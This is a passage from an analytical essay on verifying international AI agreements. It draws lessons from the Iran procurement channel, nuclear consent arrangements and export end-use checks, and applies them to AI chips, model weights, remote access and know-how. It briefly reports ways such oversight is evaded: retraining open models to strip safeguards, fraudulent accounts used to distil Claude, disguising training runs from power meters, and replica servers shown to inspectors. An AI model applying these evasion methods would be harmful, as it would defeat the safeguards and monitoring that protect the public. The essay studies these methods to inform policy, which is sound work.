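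Officials had expected far more proposals. The Washington Institute, a think tank, reported that the channel had received only 37 by June 2018, partly because banks were reluctant to finance trade with Iran. The United States had left the deal the month before, and only 15 more proposals arrived over the next six and a half years. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) shows that the working group had met 99 times by May 2025, nearly twice for every proposal. By comparison, the American export licensing agency processes about 120 applications each working day. The channel therefore provides very little evidence about whether several governments could jointly approve a large volume of trade.

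The approval rate is also a poor measure of strictness, because governments may drop a proposal they expect to fail. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium but never submitted a proposal, because other governments warned that it would fail. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016, updated 2017) describes this case and the first 16 proposals. About two thirds came from Germany, and six were for Iran's car industry. The goods included machine tools and carbon fibre, which can also be used to make missiles or centrifuges.

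Albright and Stricker wanted much stricter reviews. They found that individual government agencies often had one to five days to investigate a buyer. Suppliers had to secure a right to verify the end use, but by mid-2017 no country was reported to have done so in Iran. Some of the most sensitive work, including changes to the Fordow enrichment plant and the Arak reactor, needed only a notification. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these weaknesses mattered, because the UN could keep requests and decisions confidential, as the Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions* notes.

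A determined smuggler would have avoided the channel, and German intelligence reported that Iran kept trying to buy missile-related equipment illegally throughout 2016. But the channel made some smuggling easier to recognise, because a covert purchase of listed nuclear goods broke the rules whatever the buyer meant to do with them, much as a missile outside its declared area violated the INF Treaty.

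### How the channel closed

The Security Council resolution behind the deal had an unusual enforcement clause, known as snapback. If a member of the deal formally complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could then bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, and no other member could block their return.

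Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause on 28 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). By then the IAEA had found that Iran had nearly 50 times the agreed limit of enriched uranium. The United Nations recorded four votes in favour of keeping the sanctions lifted and nine against, and its Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September. China, Russia and Iran called the complaint void and held that the whole resolution expired on 18 October.

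The channel is closed on either account. However, the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a Council still divided in June 2026 over whether the sanctions applied. Snapback kept a veto from blocking the penalty, but the penalty still depends on each government enforcing it at its own border. An AI agreement could copy the clause, but it would have the same limit.

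### Consent for a whole programme

A supplier can also approve a long series of transfers or uses at once. Under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, the United States must have a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. These agreements usually give the US government a say over what happens to the fuel later, including whether the buyer may send it abroad or reprocess it. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in weapons.

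Japan once needed case-by-case American approval to reprocess nuclear fuel. A 1988 agreement replaced this with advance programmatic consent, which allowed reprocessing at listed facilities for an initial 30 years.

This arrangement saves the supplier a lot of paperwork and lets the buyer plan. A buyer would be unwise to spend billions of dollars on a reprocessing plant if a foreign official could stop its deliveries the next year. In return for that certainty, the buyer may accept conditions on its whole programme that it would refuse for a single shipment.

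By consenting in advance, a supplier mainly loses the ability to refuse by doing nothing. When consent is given case by case, the buyer has to make its case each time, and the supplier learns something about the programme from each application. A supplier that has already consented can refuse only by suspending a right its partner relies on, and it has to give a reason. The United States kept a power to suspend Japan's consent if the risk of proliferation rose significantly. It has not used that power, although Japan's stock of separated plutonium grew while Japan kept to the agreement. By the early 2020s the stock was about 45 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France.

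Under case-by-case consent, a change of government can turn approvals into refusals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, an American list of restricted foreign buyers. The bureau granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The periods differ in length, and the report is plainly meant to flatter the new administration, but a drop that large shows that past approvals give a buyer little assurance of future ones.

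A reasonable compromise is a standing approval that expires unless the supplier renews it, say every two years. The buyer would get some certainty, and the supplier could again refuse by doing nothing. An expiry date matters more for AI than it did for reactors, because a 30-year consent would have to cover models and chips that nobody can yet describe.

### Reports after the goods have gone

For most conventional weapons and dual-use goods, each government decides alone whether to allow an export and tells other governments later. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member countries, keeps common lists of goods to control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Arrangement's purpose as promoting transparency in these exports. Twice a year, members exchange information on weapons delivered to non-members and on licences for the more sensitive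 dual-use goods.

Its denial notices are meant for cases where a buyer refused in one country tries another. When a member refuses a licence for sensitive dual-use goods, it should tell the others within 60 days. The others may still approve the sale, but a member that approves essentially the same transaction within three years has to report that within 60 days. The country that refused may therefore learn of the approval only after the goods have left.

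The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a stronger rule. Albright and Stricker explain that if one government has refused to supply a buyer, a supplier who wants to sell that buyer a similar item must first ask that government for its reasons. They also report that Russia proposed deleting all past refusals when the Iran channel was being set up, which would have left suspicious buyers with no refusals on record.

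The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, relies on annual reports. Article 13 gives each party until 31 May to report the previous year's exports and imports of major conventional arms, so a sale made on 1 January may not appear for 17 months. Governments can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, and many report late or not at all. In principle, the exporter and the importer both report each sale, as under the chemical convention, but the exporter may count sales it authorised while the importer counts deliveries, so a mismatch is weak evidence of diversion. An AI agreement that required reports of chip sales would first need to define what counts as a sale.

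### One machine tool from order to resale

Suppose a factory in a country that borders Russia orders a precision machine tool from an American manufacturer. The tool can make car parts or missile parts.

The manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence and includes a statement from the factory about who will use the machine, where and for what. The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 in 2024. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reports that processing slowed, but it also covers the first half of 2026.

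Officials could visit the factory before they decide, but they rarely do. In the 2025 fiscal year the bureau made 54 such checks worldwide, compared with 1,786 after shipment. The decision on the machine tool will almost certainly rest on documents and intelligence.

Once the licence is granted, a freight company ships the machine to the factory, perhaps through a distributor. A specialist in Washington may later select it for a visit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how specialists made these selections in 2022 and 2023 for trade that might reach Russia or Belarus. They searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand. One looked for transactions that were 12 months old, while another looked for transactions up to five years old.

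The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer goes to see whether the machine is there and doing what the factory promised. The rating is "favourable" if it is, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user, and "unverified" if the officer can't get in or can't find the business or the machine.

Even if the visit finds the machine where it should be, the factory is still barred from reselling it to a forbidden buyer. The visit confirms only where the machine was that day, and the ban on retransfer lasts as long as the controls do.

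Diversion typically happens on the way to the named user or through a resale soon after delivery, with a trading company in a third country as the intermediary. The United States refuses licences for sensitive goods going to Russia, so its specialists concentrate on shipments that might be rerouted there. AI hardware may follow similar routes. A US indictment from March 2026 alleges that three people conspired to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

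### What the visits find

The Inspector General's audit covers 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |

About 6 percent of the checks found signs of a violation, and another 14 percent were inconclusive. If all of those inconclusive cases were diversions, the share with problems would be nearly 20 percent. Unfavourable results rose from 1 percent to 7 percent between the two years, which could mean more diversion or better targeting of visits.

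American checks on weapons exports find problems much more often. More than a third of the cases that the State Department closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The figure for 2025 was just under a third, according to the same law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The two programmes cover different goods and choose their cases differently, so the gap does not show that weapons buyers cheat five times as often as buyers of machine tools.

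Neither set of figures shows how much of the whole trade is diverted, because officials look for suspicious cases. Targeting is a sensible way to catch violators if done well, but the audit found that none of the Commerce Department's specialists carried out a risk assessment and that most of those interviewed didn't know or use the main targeting guidelines. The resulting checks were neither well targeted nor random. Choosing a few hundred of each year's visits at random would give officials a baseline for judging their targeting. If 300 random visits found 6 percent of goods missing, for example, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 9 percent.

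The follow-up was also weak. Specialists are supposed to open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check and to nominate unverified buyers for a public warning list, but did not always do so. During the audit period the bureau opened 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus and closed 7. A case generally takes four to five years. If an officer visits our factory a year after delivery and finds the machine gone, a penalty might come five or six years after the sale.

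Weapons transfers have a similar weakness. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners in February 2025. The State Department, which has to investigate them, relied mainly on the Defense Department to spot them.

### What a supplier can still do

A supplier that discovers a diversion can ask for the goods back but can seldom force their return. American law requires most nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States the right to demand the return of what it supplied if the buyer tests a nuclear device or abandons safeguards. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 test, but India kept running the Canadian-supplied reactor until 2010.

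Cutting off future supplies works better, but only while the buyer still needs something from the supplier. Some reactors depend on imported fuel for decades. A machine tool may need only spare parts, which the buyer can also get through a trading company, and a buyer who has copied a design needs nothing more from its original owner.

The exporter is the easiest party to punish because the supplier country's own courts have jurisdiction over it. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports civil and criminal penalties of about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The increase is weaker evidence of better detection than it appears, because a single settlement, with the software company Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Still, an exporter that has seen a competitor pay that much has good reason to check its next customer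 more carefully before shipping.

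## Transfers of AI chips, model weights and access

A seller of advanced AI chips applies to the same American bureau as the machine-tool maker, and officials may likewise visit the buyer after delivery. Model weights, remote access and know-how can cross a border without going through customs, so governments have fewer chances to check them. These four kinds of transfer also differ in how much a supplier can do if it later regrets the transfer.

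### What a chip licence checks

Chips are the easiest of the four to see in advance because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A government with influence over these firms can insist on approving sales before they happen.

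Until January 2026, American officials started from a presumption that they would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 chip for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip can do each second with the length of the numbers it works on. A chip must score below 21,000, and the H200 scores about 16,000. The applicant must also meet several conditions:

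- **Supply.** The sale must not delay orders from American customers. The total processing performance of the chips sent to China must be no more than half that of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Use.** The chips must not be for military or weapons purposes, and listed military users must not have remote access to them.
- **Customers.** The buyer must explain how it screens its own users. The applicant must name any intended cloud customers from China and seven other countries.
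- **Security.** The applicant must describe how the buyer will physically protect the chips.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

The laboratory test checks the chips in advance, but it only shows that they are no more powerful than the licence allows. Most of the evidence about who will use them comes from the buyer. The bureau promises to confirm the applicant's claims routinely, but the rule does not provide for inspections inside Chinese data centres.

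The 50 percent cap is also looser than it sounds because it counts every sale since the product launched, so it rises with each American purchase and never falls. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000.

Some of the buyers commented on the terms. According to *Top Five Takeaways from NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, sent Teter draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and later presented their position to American officials. In any treaty, the states that will be inspected help write the rules, but they normally accept obligations in return. Outsiders would need to see the companies' edits to judge whether they weakened the conditions.

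On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in a single quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That would be enough for roughly 77,000 chips at the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000. The quarter ended on 25 October, and on 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason.

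China's government was also blocking imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. On these figures, Beijing was holding up far more chips than had reached Chinese buyers.

American policy is more permissive towards the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. AsiaOne reports that Washington loosened its controls on the Emirates further in July 2026. American officials can visit a data centre in the Gulf more easily than one in China, but the Gulf operator can still rent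 its chips to Chinese companies.

### Finding the chips after delivery

An inspector who visits a data centre has to know that the machines are real. In a March 2026 indictment over $2.5 billion of servers, American prosecutors allege that the conspirators used replica servers to deceive inspectors. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors also allege that about $510 million of the equipment went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. No court has ruled on these charges, but an inspector who only counted servers would miss the kind of deception alleged.

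Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which a data centre's operator installs, reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, which should expose a replica. It does not offer this proof for Hopper chips, including the one that Washington has been licensing for China.

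Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up.

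Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made the software a condition for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. Nvidia has not announced any penalties for refusing. If Koopmanschap and Barten's total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips is comparable, the software covers about half a percent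 of them.

A company that profits from sales may also be slow to treat a missing chip as a warning. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter believes that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. In October 2025, he ordered Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, but Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in the region. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a non-profit that linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

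Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

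The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement, so the rule might not apply until the end of 2027. It also let the department choose among several mechanisms, including location software and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be random, so a host could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the theory of inspection games supports the objection. The department could meet it without a change to the bill by choosing audit dates at random.

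None of these tools recovers a diverted chip. Jacobs notes that Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off, because Nvidia wanted to reassure customers who feared a hidden kill switch. The American government has not always pressed for the return of diverted chips either. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that official guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves.

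Chips become less useful with age. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's best, so a stolen one gives a leading developer less of an advantage each year. But a slow audit will usually find a stolen chip only after the early months, when the chip is most valuable.

### Copying and publishing weights

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte if each parameter uses one byte. A 10-gigabit connection can copy them in under 14 minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the copy would take about nine days, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice. The link could still carry text answers to several thousand users at once. A limit on network traffic would not prevent an employee from copying the weights to a storage drive and carrying it out of the building.

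The United States no longer has a specific export control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included one, but the government never enforced the rule and removed all of it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The H200 rule still contains a narrower condition. If a Chinese buyer rents out its H200s, neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer weights trained on those chips to users not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing the weights, because they could not name everyone who might download them. To enforce the condition, officials would have to prove which chips the developer had used.

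Published model weights may reveal which chips a developer used for training. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If other researchers confirm the method, governments will be able to check for such training without the developer's cooperation. The check would not prove smuggling, though, because a Chinese company might have rented the Blackwells in another country.

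Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so a downloaded copy may answer requests that the model refuses on the company's servers. Only a check before publication can prevent harm from the model, though a later audit can help the developer decide about its next one.

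Even a successful check only delays the spread of a dangerous ability, because open models tend to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. At that pace, if a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January, an open one will probably have it by about May. The lag for a particular ability could be much longer or shorter, since the estimate is for general capability.

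A developer that publishes its models may gain little time by holding one back. If a competitor will publish a similar model in three weeks, holding back delays open access to that capability by only three weeks. Checks on open releases therefore have to cover all the leading open developers, including those in China. A national pause has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

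### The case for open release

Open weights have large benefits. Researchers can examine and modify a model without the developer's permission, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Small firms can build on it without worrying that a supplier will raise the price or cut them off. Wide availability also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to control the technology.

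Supporters also argue that critics exaggerate the danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call for comparing what people can do with an open model to what they can already do with closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines. They found too little research to establish how much risk open models add.

This is the right comparison, but regulators need to choose the baseline carefully. If they compare each model with the one before, ten releases could each raise the chance of a successful attack by 5 percent and pass as minor, although together they would raise it by 63 percent. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would avoid this. Regulators would also have to revise their verdict as models improve, so evidence from 2024 is of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

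Another reply is that many of the benefits do not depend on having the newest weights. A hospital can often use a model that is six months old, and a developer can give researchers deeper access on its own servers. This reply is less convincing on independence, since a company that controls access can refuse its critics, and a government can order the company to cut off foreign users. Publishing weights remains sensible for most models. For the few most capable ones, a test and some months of monitored access before release are a modest burden and can prevent a mistake that nobody can correct.

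### Renting chips and models

Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips were able to rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

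Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s.

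At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to complete 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The threshold therefore covers large clusters, but smaller ones could still complete runs that the treaty would ban. A customer could also rent from several data centres. The rule adds the centres' capacity together if they share computing resources or workloads, but operators who don't know about each other's contracts cannot calculate the total.

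Usually only the provider can see who is renting its chips, so the government has to rely on providers and their suppliers. An exporter must keep records of how a data centre operator checks who owns its customers. If the operator will not answer the exporter's questions, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping anything.

The duty continues after delivery. The operator of a data centre in the Emirates needs a licence before providing a Chinese company with more than the threshold. Operators that already did so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. This improves on the single visit to the machine-tool factory because the operator must act when the use changes. An operator outside American jurisdiction could ignore the duty, but would risk losing access to future chips.

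The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give investigators figures to compare with the exporters' reports.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental, despite its earlier advice. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one. A legal challenge could therefore succeed unless Congress acts. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions on overseas data centres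 to the AI Overwatch Act.

AI developers can be selective about access by giving different customers different versions of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of testers had access to its full cyber abilities. This amounts to checking each user as well as the model in advance. OpenAI can admit more people as it learns how testers use the model, and remove anyone who abuses it. The weakness is that a vetted user may share an account or pass on the results.

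Remote access is the easiest of the four transfers to reverse, because a provider can close an account in seconds. But a company that rents 750 chips for 39 days to train a model still has the model after the lease ends.

Cutting off a tenant achieves less when the tenant owns its chips, because the landlord can stop supplying power but cannot control where the hardware goes next. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for tens of thousands of chips.

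### Disputes over know-how

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on its Claude models' answers, a practice called distillation. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. In the same month OpenAI complained to a congressional committee that DeepSeek was copying its models in a similar way.

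Anthropic based its accusation on internet addresses, data about the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen similar activity. That is reasonable evidence that the accounts were connected. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use when looking at one account at a time. But the logs belong to Anthropic, which competes with those it accused and favours tighter chip controls. The logs also cannot show how much of the material was used in training or how much it improved the resulting models.

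Similar answers from two models are even weaker evidence of copying, because the internet contains a lot of AI-written text, which developers may collect without meaning to copy anyone. An independent examiner with confidential access to the accuser's logs and the accused's training data could settle much of the dispute, but no agreement gives anyone that access when one developer is American and the other Chinese.

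Governments have had more success with stolen documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems to benefit businesses in China. He had uploaded the files to a personal account, which left records. The conviction came about three years after most of the copying, which took place in 2022 and 2023. An engineer who changes jobs and takes only what he remembers leaves no such records. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

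Published research spreads know-how. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations of their treaty harder to detect, and would verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Such a ban would be difficult to define, because the same paper may help one team train a cheaper medical model and another stay below a compute threshold. It would also have to apply before publication, because later checks cannot reverse the spread of a published result.

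These leaks weaken a strategy that Scher and Thiergart considered in 2024. They thought an international agreement might be unnecessary if the United States preserved its lead through strong export controls on chips and very good security for model weights. But those measures would not stop customers from learning from a model's answers or employees from taking their experience to new jobs.

### The four transfers compared

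| Transfer | Can anyone see it beforehand? | Can anyone check it afterwards? | Can the supplier undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Yes for licensed sales, but seldom for smuggling | Yes, through visits and location software, if the operator cooperates | Rarely, though the supplier can stop future sales and chips lose value with age |
| **Model weights** | Only if the developer announces a release or needs approval; theft usually gives no warning | Published copies are easy to find, but private ones are not | No, once copies are outside the supplier's control |
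| **Remote access** | Yes, by the provider, if it knows who the customer really is | Yes, for as long as the provider keeps its logs | Yes for future use, but not for what the user has already made or learned |
| **Know-how** | Rarely | Partly, because copied files and mass queries leave records but memories do not | No |

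## Detecting a violation in time to respond

An inspector's deadline for finding copied weights or a smuggled chip depends on what the violator can do in the meantime. Nuclear inspectors have set their deadlines this way for decades.

### How nuclear inspectors set a deadline

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It defines the conversion time as how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, and the timeliness goal as how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity has gone missing.

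| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the conversion times assume that a cheating country already has the plants it needs, has tested its methods (perhaps on dummy components), and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. For a country this well prepared, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. Inspectors may take longer in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity, presumably because a cheat there would have more left to do.

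Even so, the one-month goal is lenient. A country that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb parts in seven to ten days, about three weeks before the next monthly visit.

A deadline for detecting AI violations would need similar estimates of how much computing power is enough to matter and how long its owner would take to produce a dangerous model. Compute thresholds are an attempt to set the amount, but governments have no agreed figure for the time. Any such figure would also go out of date, because better chips and training methods keep shortening the time needed.

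### One year and 24 days

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to give other governments more time to notice a violation, argue about the evidence, and respond with sanctions or force. American officials believed at the time that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that this "breakout time" would be at least a year for the first ten years. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

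The deal also set a 24-day limit on resolving disputes over access to suspicious undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach agreement. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. Decisions needed only five of the commission's eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection even if they voted together.

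Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean a site. Supporters replied, correctly, that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, but some weapons research uses no uranium. For AI, the critics' argument would be the stronger one, because a deleted model leaves nothing like uranium dust.

Twenty-four days is about 7 percent of a year, so the access procedure fitted easily within the one-year window. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran exceeded the deal's limits, and by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. The access procedure would have taken twice as long as that, had it still been working.

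### After detection

Inspectors can detect a violation in time for a response and still change nothing. In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection—What?*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a potential violator fears detection only if it fears what will follow, so a government entering an agreement should know how it would react as well as what it could detect. This may be difficult for a democracy, whose leaders have to persuade the public that a violation is real and serious enough to justify the burden of responding.

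Germany announced in 1935 that it was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, so no inspector was needed to detect the violation. About three months later, Britain signed an agreement that accepted a larger German navy. The response to a known violation was also a weakness of the INF Treaty. The United States made its accusation public five years before the treaty ended, and most of that time was spent deciding what to do about a missile it had already found.

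The condition for timely detection therefore has to include the response:

*D* + *ℓ* < *w*

*D* is the time from the start of a violation until someone detects it, *ℓ* is the further time until a response takes effect, and *w* is the response window. Suppose a secret training run takes 60 days and a monitor flags it on day 10. If the governments then spend 20 days requesting records, 9 days inspecting and 30 days deciding what to do, the response comes on day 69. A sensor that flagged the run immediately would bring the response forward only to day 59, one day before the run ends.

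### How fast a response to a training run has to be

In Daley's imagined agreement between the United States and China, the time to respond to a violation runs out once the developer has trained and copied the model. Daley thinks large training runs are a good target for monitoring for now, because they need chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. To use that evidence in time, he wants chips that report on the work during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and gradually increasing consequences.

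Graduated consequences would probably save the most time. Governments could require closer inspections based on fairly weak evidence while they debated whether to suspend market access. If the only available penalty is to end the agreement, they will want to be almost certain of a violation before acting.

For a declared cluster, the response has to be faster than diplomacy. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power meter needs nearly twice the computing, which would stretch the run to about five and a half days. An alarm after one day would leave four and a half days, which is long enough for inspectors to have the chips switched off but too short for a diplomatic procedure like Iran's.

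Failing to detect a single run need not be a disaster, because one model at the limit may give its owner little lasting advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* points out that once one side detects a defection, it can immediately abandon the agreement as well, which reduces the benefit of defecting first. But if a short violation would let a country do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before others can respond, an agreement enforced by hardware might be more stable than one that relies on detection.

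### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies this longer window, in which one country catches up with another that has kept its promise to pause. The leader starts six months ahead. Both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes development.

The follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader. There is less left to copy as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

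*T\** = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, *T\** is about 12 months. Copying then accounts for 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. In the fuller version, where research speeds up as AI improves, the figure is 81 percent.

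The time available to detect a violation and respond shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of the computing used for it, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating starts with twice the capacity and catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.74 months, although the leader's visible advantage in capability has not changed.

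A fixed inspection deadline can therefore fail without anyone noticing. Suppose inspectors promise to find any violation within a year, and the follower starts cheating in month 12 of the pause. Inspectors who find out ten months later have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

### What deterrence costs

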